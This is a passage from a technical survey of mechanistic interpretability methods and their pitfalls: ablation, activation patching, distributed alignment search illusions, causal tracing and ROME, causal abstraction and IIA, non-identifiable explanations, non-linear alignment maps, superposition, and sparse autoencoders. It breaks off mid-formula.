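In the adding network, *h* averages 9.5 when the first digit is 5 and 7.5 when it is 3. Adding the difference, 2, during a run on 3 + 4 produces the answer 9, as if the first digit were 5. But with α at 10, *h* becomes 27. No pair of digits produces a total above 18, so the network's answer, 18, reveals little about how it normally adds. Similarly, strong steering can be a good way to control a language model but weak evidence about what the model does without steering.

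### Why a causal effect is not yet a role

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the processor in an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers already understood completely. In a simulation, they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The few hundred that remained were necessary for some games but not others. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors are specific to Donkey Kong and others to Space Invaders.

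That conclusion would be badly wrong, because the transistors make up simple devices such as full adders, which are not specific to any game. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but "needed for Donkey Kong" does not describe what a transistor does. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Isolating a single operation is also difficult in language models, because even a short answer about geography requires grammar, recall and attention to the format of the question.

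Ablation can also miss parts that matter. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect" in language models, in which other components compensate for one that an experimenter has disabled. Suppose one attention head normally adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer, and a later head adds nothing. If the later head adds 2 points when the first is missing, ablating the first lowers the score by only 1. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that this self-repair is often partial and varies in extent from input to input, so researchers can't use a fixed correction.

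Hu and colleagues take an example of the opposite error from birdsong research. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing immediately, but permanent damage to the same region causes problems that soon disappear. The sudden silencing seems to have also disturbed circuits downstream, which made the region look more important for singing than it was.

Researchers can look for backups by disabling several parts at once. In mice, a region on each side of the brain helps prepare movements. If scientists briefly silence one side, its activity soon recovers, but if they silence both, the activity does not recover before the mouse has to move. Each side can evidently compensate for the other, which scientists could not have learned by silencing only one.

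Hu and colleagues call an effect of this kind causal relevance, and distinguish it from a causal role. To establish a role, researchers must say what operation they think a part performs, then use that to predict which later activations will change, when and how, and which will stay roughly the same. If *h* holds the total, setting it to 12 should make the network output 12 whatever the digits are. If *h* were only a switch that turned the network on, the network would still give the correct answer with *h* set to any large enough value. Ablation cannot tell these possibilities apart, because the network would fail without *h* in either case.

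### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Features often lie along directions that span many neurons, so researchers have looked for ways to patch a single direction. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can succeed without finding anything the network normally uses.

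Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input *x*:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit copies the input, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activity from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, both units increase by 2. The hidden activity becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The patch changes the output because it adds information from the first unit to the second, which is normally inactive.

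Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John gives something to someone, so the model should supply "Mary". Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the preference. When they patched only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

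Patching a direction in the residual stream worked much better. It removed the whole preference and left the model leaning slightly, on average, towards the other name. Restricting the patch to the part of the direction that certain later attention heads can read weakened the effect only a little. Makelov and colleagues also showed that earlier heads known to supply information about position write to this direction, and that it closely resembles the direction that most affects which name the later heads select. This evidence begins to establish the direction's role, because it connects the direction to the heads that write to it and the heads that use it.

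Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit from 1 to 5 gives the correct output of 5. Removing everything in that direction that cannot affect the output before patching gives only 1.8. The test therefore classes the third unit as an illusion, even though that unit produces the whole output. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that do not affect later layers, and that a good description of the activations can include some of that variation.

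They also thought the GPT-2 result was weak. The MLP patch changed the model's choice of name only 4.2% of the time, which they took as a failure to find any relevant structure. A measure based on preferences can exaggerate small changes. If a model favours one name with a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues preferred this measure because several components often contribute to the same behaviour, and three contributions of that size could together change the answer.

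Both sides agree that this MLP carries little information about the order of the names. They disagree about whether a careful user of the method would have concluded that it carries more. Wu and colleagues are right that the test that removes ignored variation is unreliable by itself, but comparing the direction with the whole MLP doesn't depend on that test.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why this comparison is useful. They prove that if one divides an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the three-unit network, which is simple enough for the sum to be exact, replacing 1 with 5 raises the output by 4. The misleading direction contributes +4, the direction perpendicular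 to it within the first two units contributes −4, and the third unit contributes +4. In normal use, the first two contributions cancel.

Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favors one that leaves out whatever counteracts that effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that, on a published set of tasks, the typical score for distributed alignment search was two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, so it had come mainly from the training objective.

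It is less clear how often this produces a false account of an ordinary model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and kept the pathways inactive on every test prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of successful interventions using directions trained on the altered models depended mostly on the planted pathways, at least when these produced unusual activity in individual units. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such activity. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one grammatical task, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to be genuine from the search. Their method can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range, so the low figures do not rule out false accounts.

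### Where a language model keeps its facts

Factual recall is the best-known case of researchers moving from finding a cause to claiming a role. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

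Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped when Meng and colleagues held the MLPs at their noisy values, which suggests that the information has to pass through the MLPs in the middle layers.

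They proposed that these MLPs look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME, which treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory. A "key" vector *k* stands for the subject, and multiplying it by the matrix *W* retrieves a "value" vector, which contains information about the subject. ROME finds a new value *v* that makes the model give a different answer, such as Paris, and then changes the matrix so that

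$$\hat{W}k = v$$

while disturbing its other memories as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took the success of editing as support for their account of where models store facts.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the two findings are related. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits to that fact should work best in the layers where tracing has the largest effect. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

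They got much the same result with other editing methods, other measures of success and another way of locating facts. This suggests that the result wasn't simply due to a lack of variation in ROME's scores, which averaged above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Even when they redesigned the edits to resemble tracing more closely, for instance by making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, tracing explained at most about 3% more of the variation.

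Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. The finding therefore weakens editing as a way of confirming a location more than it weakens tracing itself, because the place where an engineer can most easily change the answer may not be where the information normally travels.

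Makelov and colleagues proposed an explanation for the mismatch. They showed that, over a wide range of layers, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP. Such an edit could create a new route to the answer through a layer that played no part in recalling the original fact. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the intervention lost almost all its effect. Wu and colleagues criticise this kind of test, so the result does not prove that the edits are illusory. They also object to a related experiment that trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, because a direction trained on a single pair may do no more than produce one answer.

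Later tests also cast doubt on whether ROME edits facts at all. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes an edit that made GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada. If the model had learned this as a fact, it should also be able to name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, and to answer correctly when the question uses synonyms. ROME did much worse on these tests than on the edited statement, and the paper concludes that ROME changes associations between particular words.

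The tracing results are still good evidence that activations in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, help determine the answer. Neither these results nor a successful edit shows that the weights in those layers store the fact. Merullo and colleagues came closer to establishing a role with the Warsaw vector, because they named the operation it performs and tried the vector, with mixed success, on an unrelated prompt.

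### Random networks as a control

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one test in twenty will give a positive result by chance.

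In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem and several worse ones. They took BERT, an older language model, randomized all its weights and ran it on 300 film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this with better than trivial accuracy. The network had learned nothing, but even random weights turn different words into different vectors, so a probe can still pick up on words like "awful". Other researchers have obtained plausible features and circuits from random networks.

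Their first remedy is to run the same analysis on random versions of the network and see whether the trained one does better. The probability of it beating all of 20 random versions by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Researchers can also randomise only some of the layers, or shuffle the labels, depending on which alternative they want to rule out. When Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially. Causal methods can be tested the same way. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the MLP they were studying with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect on GPT-2's choice of name.

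Beating a random network shows that training produced something relevant, but it may not show what. Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. They want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. An explanation *e* then has an average error over those questions:

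$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

Here *q* is a question, such as what the network would do if someone changed an activation, and *D* measures how much the two answers differ. If several explanations have equally low error, researchers should report all of them, with an estimate of the uncertainty, not just the one their method happened to produce.

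To see why the choice of questions matters, suppose the adding network keeps two copies of the running total and uses whichever is larger. During a run on 3 + 4, raising either copy to 9 changes the answer to 9, so an experimenter could argue equally well that either one is where the network keeps its total. Lowering either copy alone to 5 does nothing, which might suggest that neither matters. Lowering both to 5 changes the answer to 5, but someone who had changed the copies only one at a time would have had no reason to expect this.

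## When an algorithm counts as a correct description of a network

Causal abstraction specifies in advance which changes to a network an explanation has to predict the effects of. Researchers write the explanation as an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and make the same change to both. The algorithm counts as a correct description if both respond the same way to every change. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and it is the field's most exact definition of a successful reduction.

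### Making the same change twice

The definition treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. In the network, or low-level model, the variables are activations and the rules come from the weights. The algorithm, or high-level model, has far fewer variables, and each has a meaning, such as "the sum of the first two numbers". An intervention fixes one variable at a chosen value, overriding its rule, while the rest of the computation runs as usual.

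An alignment links the algorithm to the network by assigning each variable its own group of neurons and a rule, τ, for translating their activations into the variable's value. Some neurons may belong to no group. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable, so the alignment has to specify this.

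*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network that takes two pairs of items and outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does. For the first pair, *x*₁ and *x*₂, two neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). If both items are 3, both neurons are 0. If the items are 3 and 5, the neurons are 0 and 2. The rule τ therefore translates "these two neurons are equal" as "the first pair matches", since the value of one neuron alone is not enough to establish a match.

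The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* in an agreed set,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *N*ᵢ is the network under the intervention, and the right-hand side is the algorithm under the corresponding intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it.

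In practice researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it takes on a different input. On the network's side this is activation patching, but now the algorithm predicts exactly what the patch should do. The input that the network is processing is the base, *b*, and the input that supplies the new value is the source, *s*. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap:

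$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[N_{b\leftarrow s} = A_{b\leftarrow s}\right]$$

*D* is the set of pairs, and the bracket counts as 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't.

### Adding three digits

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network adds *a* and *b* first, then adds *c*. Suppose the network has two hidden units, *p* and *q*, and outputs *p* + *q*. The alignment matches *p* to *a* + *b*, and *q* to *c*.

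For example, the base could be (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, and the source could be (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the swap replaces the intermediate sum 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then copies *p* from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, the swap confirms the alignment.

But one success is weak evidence. Imagine a second network in which *p* is really *b* + *c*, and *q* is *a*. The same swap raises *p* from 5 to 11, and the output is 11 + 1, which is also 12. The false hypothesis passes because *a* and *c* both happen to be 3 higher in the source. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) exposes the difference:

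| Source copied into (1, 2, 3) | Algorithm predicts | Network that adds *a* + *b* first | Network that adds *b* + *c* first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 12 | 15 |

The second row refutes the alignment for the second network. On that network, the alignment predicts the right output for only 6.7% of the million possible pairs of inputs. On the first network, it predicts the right output for every pair. If the matching test for *q* also succeeds on every pair, the algorithm is an abstraction of the first network.

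*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same idea to a version of GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares five hypotheses about each layer: that the model has added nothing yet, that it has added one of the three possible pairs, or that it has added all three numbers. The IIA of each hypothesis at each layer indicates how the calculation progresses.

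A trained network may also keep its variables in a mixture. Write *s* for *a* + *b*, and suppose a third network has these two neurons:

$$n_1 = 0.6s - 0.8c, \qquad n_2 = 0.8s + 0.6c$$

The network outputs −0.2*n*₁ + 1.4*n*₂, which always equals *s* + *c*. Copying only *n*₁ from the run on (4, 5, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) produces 6.24, and copying only *n*₂ produces 17.76. Neither is 12, the algorithm's result for the same swap, so no single neuron matches the algorithm's variable.

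The remedy is an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Here, a rotation recovers *s* and *c* from the two neurons. The experimenter replaces *s* with 9, leaves *c* at 3 and rotates back, which sets the neurons to 3 and 9 and makes the output 12. Distributed alignment search can learn such a rotation, using the algorithm's predictions as the target. In a network trained to compare two pairs of items, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched the obvious algorithm, but they could find the algorithm by rotating just one layer's activations.

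Geiger and colleagues had tried a harder case in 2021. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT got 88.5% of the test right, and an older recurrent design got 46.3%. One algorithm for the task compares the two sentences word by word and then phrase by phrase, moving up a tree. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT-based model partly followed this structure, while the weaker model showed no sign of it. This finding is more informative than the accuracy scores because it offers a reason why one model did so much better.

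An algorithm usually matches a network only partly, and a middling interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is hard to interpret. The algorithm might be exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest, or it might be slightly unreliable on all of them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for subsets of inputs within which every swap succeeds, instead of reporting one overall score. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that even a high score supports the alignment only on the pairs that researchers tested.

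Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a related test that mainly uses swaps that should not change the answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as resampling that should preserve the network's behaviour. If *p* holds *a* + *b*, then copying *p* from a run on (0, 3, 8) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should leave the answer at 6, because *a* + *b* is 3 in both runs. In the network that adds *b* + *c* first, the same swap would change the answer to 12. The test can be too easy to pass. The hypothesis that *p* records every detail of the input always passes, even though it explains nothing, because it permits swaps only between identical inputs.

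### Many explanations of one small network

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA compares outputs without checking the algorithm's inner workings, so it cannot distinguish between two algorithms that give the same output for every swap. This raises the problem of identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the rules for judging it leave only one candidate.

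In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to list the candidates. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched using both of the methods researchers commonly use.

Some researchers find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels, which made 45,543 explanations in total.

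Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried this approach with only two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. Both matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, in a total of 159 different ways.

In another of their XOR networks, a circuit had 24 valid interpretations. One neuron in its first layer was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one input was 1, and least active when both were 1. If the neuron counts as "on" above −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are 1, which is NAND. If the threshold is 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0, which is NOR. The neuron is labeled NAND in half of the interpretations and NOR in the other half.

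The count makes this case look more alarming than it is. The neuron seems to register how many inputs are 1, and a description that allowed it three values would cover both labels. Some of the multiplicity therefore comes from forcing a graded signal into two categories. This doesn't explain why so many different circuits could each do the task alone.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network.

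Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. This makes sense because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. XOR also has only four distinct inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few chances to tell explanations apart. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a language model, so we don't know whether valid ones are similarly plentiful there.

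### Any network, any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues assigned meanings to neurons. Alignment maps allow much more freedom, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, the test for causal abstraction is nearly empty. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it:

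1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

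These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof constructs a map that works like an enormous lookup table. In the earlier example, the network adds *b* + *c* first, and the false hypothesis is that it adds *a* + *b* first. Each input produces different activations, so the map can encode the whole input in each of its new coordinates. A swap then combines a code for (4, 5, 9) with a code for (1, 2, 3). No real input produces that combination, so the map can send it to any state. The two codes determine the algorithm's answer, 12, and the map sends the combination to an unused state for which the network outputs 12, such as *a* = 0.5 and *b* + *c* = 11.5. Repeating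 this for every pair gives the false hypothesis a perfect score, and requires only that the network have different activations for each input and some way to produce each answer.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find one, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used reversible neural networks as non-linear alignment maps and varied their size to make them more or less powerful.

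Sutter and colleagues first tested a small network trained to compare two pairs of items, using an algorithm that checks each pair separately. With rotations, IIA was substantially lower in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the algorithm's variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. The most powerful map also scored above 80% on a network with random weights. However, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for another algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to use the information, which further experiments suggested was present.

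They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task like the one about Mary and John, in which the model has to supply the right name. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names recur in the same order or the reverse. Only the two largest models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and IIA reached 100% even on models with random weights, though it was lower for the smallest models after training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most powerful map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. Rotations approached a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

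Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network uses but stores in a more complicated way. If they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for, and there is no agreed way to decide how complex a map to allow. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where the concern was that a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself.

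### Keeping the map simple

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which is reasonable. A later layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation that anyone had found in a pretrained large language model, though some features need more than one dimension. However, a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences is known to use a non-linear representation. It stores each symbol as a direction and the symbol's position as the length of the vector, so one line can hold the same symbol at several positions.

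Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) starts with an imaginary case. English verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the keys are"), but not in gender. Suppose a language model has an extra neuron that is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as it would without it. But there is a direction halfway between this neuron and one that controls the verb's number, and replacing the value along that direction with the value from a "woman" sentence can turn "is" into "are". By the usual test, the model now seems to follow a rule that female subjects take plural verbs.

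Sutter and colleagues trained maps that produced this effect in an unaltered Pythia model. The maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, adding a linear transformation of two coordinates. Sutter and colleagues also proved that an invertible linear map can always create such a "parasite feature" if one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another steers the output, and the groups are sufficiently compact and well separated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

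A parasite can look plausible, unlike the rule about women and plural verbs. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by carrying a 1 as schoolchildren do. If so, copying the carry variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not find this variable with rotations. The slightly more flexible map produced the expected change, but removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated. More tellingly, Sutter and colleagues could use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the map had supplied the connection between that information and the answer.

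They also offer a way to recognise a parasite. In genuine number agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lie in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lie in the region where it produces plural verbs. In the parasites, the inputs differed along one direction and the outputs changed along a perpendicular one. Researchers can check this after finding a map, so restricting the map is still worthwhile if they don't rely on the restriction alone.

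The restriction weakens the reductionist assumption that a network's decomposition is a fact about the network, because the parts researchers find now depend on what they already believe about how networks store information. Failure to find an algorithm is also ambiguous, because the network might not use it or might use it in a form the map cannot express.

### Demanding success on new cases

Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it, since a lookup table should fail on cases it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. Their non-linear maps worked on new sentences with names from the training set, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

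The new cases need to differ from the original ones in a way that could expose an incorrect map. The parasite features also passed on held-out examples, because new sentences about men and women still differ along the same direction. Testing on a random held-out tenth of the data would detect a map that had memorised particular pairs, but not one that had joined two unrelated directions.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend a version of this response on philosophical grounds. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that simple definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a program, since a clever enough mapping can match the system's states to the program's steps. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem about alignment maps as an even stronger version of this argument, and they largely accept it. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if some reversible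 map makes the interventions match. Their reason is that an experimenter can use such a map to control the network in the algorithm's terms, though the map may lack explanatory value.

Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. If it doesn't, the child's internal state represented only the sameness of certain pictures, not sameness in general. An equivalent test for a language model might be to change the currency from dollars to lira in a question about whether a price lies between two others. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on such variants.

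This reply is the most convincing, because much of what people want from an explanation is to predict behaviour on untested inputs. But it makes the four parts of the reductionist assumption less independent. If a description counts as correct only when it holds for new cases, researchers cannot first establish what a part does and then ask whether that role is stable, because the evidence for the role already includes some stability. How far the description can be trusted depends on the range of cases tested.

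### Accepting several explanations

A network may have more than one correct explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they accept both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers a pragmatic standard on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on those grounds.

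Méloux and colleagues also consider ways to reduce the number of competing explanations. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different account because it needed one more neuron. A stricter use of causal abstraction might help more. IIA lets researchers ignore whatever they leave out of the alignment, whereas the full theory requires them to account for all of the network's states and to justify each omission causally.

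Whether having several explanations is a problem depends on what they are used for. If they all predict the same behaviour on every input that matters, a person who only wants predictions can choose whichever is easiest to understand. The network is still legible, though the role assigned to a part is only one useful description among others. The problem is greater for localisation, because researchers can no longer speak of *the* circuit for a behaviour. To remove a dangerous behaviour, they would need to know whether all the circuits that can produce it share a part. If they don't, disabling the one circuit the researchers found could leave the behaviour intact.

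## Which parts are the right units

All these tests begin with a choice of parts. An experimenter can patch one neuron, a direction, or a whole layer. A mechanism that is simple in one set of units may look complicated in another. Researchers have proposed four main kinds of unit. Neurons are the units a network already has. Directions, and subspaces made of several directions, can involve many neurons. Learned features are directions that researchers find by training a second model on the activations. Parameter components are pieces of the weights.

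Since *Zoom In*, most researchers have switched from neurons to learned features as their unit of analysis, but several groups went back to neurons in 2026.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are a natural choice of unit because the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate would leave the model's outputs unchanged, apart from details of the normalisation step.

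Neurons are difficult to use as units because many seem to be polysemantic, like the one in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

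The usual explanation was superposition. On the definition in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, superposition occurs when a network linearly represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Suppose a network has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to record whether a text mentions rain, chess or Portugal. It can give each topic a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

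$$\text{rain} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{chess} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{Portugal} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The activations are the sum of the directions for the topics the text mentions. To read a topic, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that topic's direction and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Rain reading | Chess reading | Portugal reading |
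|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Portugal | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain and chess | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when a text mentions only one topic. When it mentions two, each reads at half strength, and when it mentions all three, they cancel out, giving the same readings as a text that mentions none of them. How much this matters depends on how rare the topics are. If each appears independently in one text in a hundred, two or more appear together in only about 3 texts in 10,000, but if each appears in half of all texts, this happens half the time.

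Neither neuron has a single meaning. The first responds to all three topics, and the second is positive for chess and negative for Portugal. Anyone who studied the neurons one at a time would find them confusing, even though each topic has a well-defined direction.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon, when the features were rare.

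Larger spaces have room for many more features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64, whereas the directions in the triangle overlap by 1/2. If 100 unrelated features are present at once, their overlaps add noise of about √100/64, or 0.16, to the reading of another feature, which should be 0 or 1.

A polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition. In the network that mixed *s* and *c*, a rotation was enough to separate them because the network had as many neurons as variables. When a layer has more features than neurons, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, so researchers need more directions than the layer has neurons.

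### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns such a list from the activations alone. It is a small network that converts an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers, *f*, and then rebuilds *x* from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix *W*_d is a direction in activation space, and these columns make up the dictionary. Each number in *f* is the strength of one dictionary entry on the current input. Researchers collect activations from millions or billions of tokens and train the autoencoder to minimise

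$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

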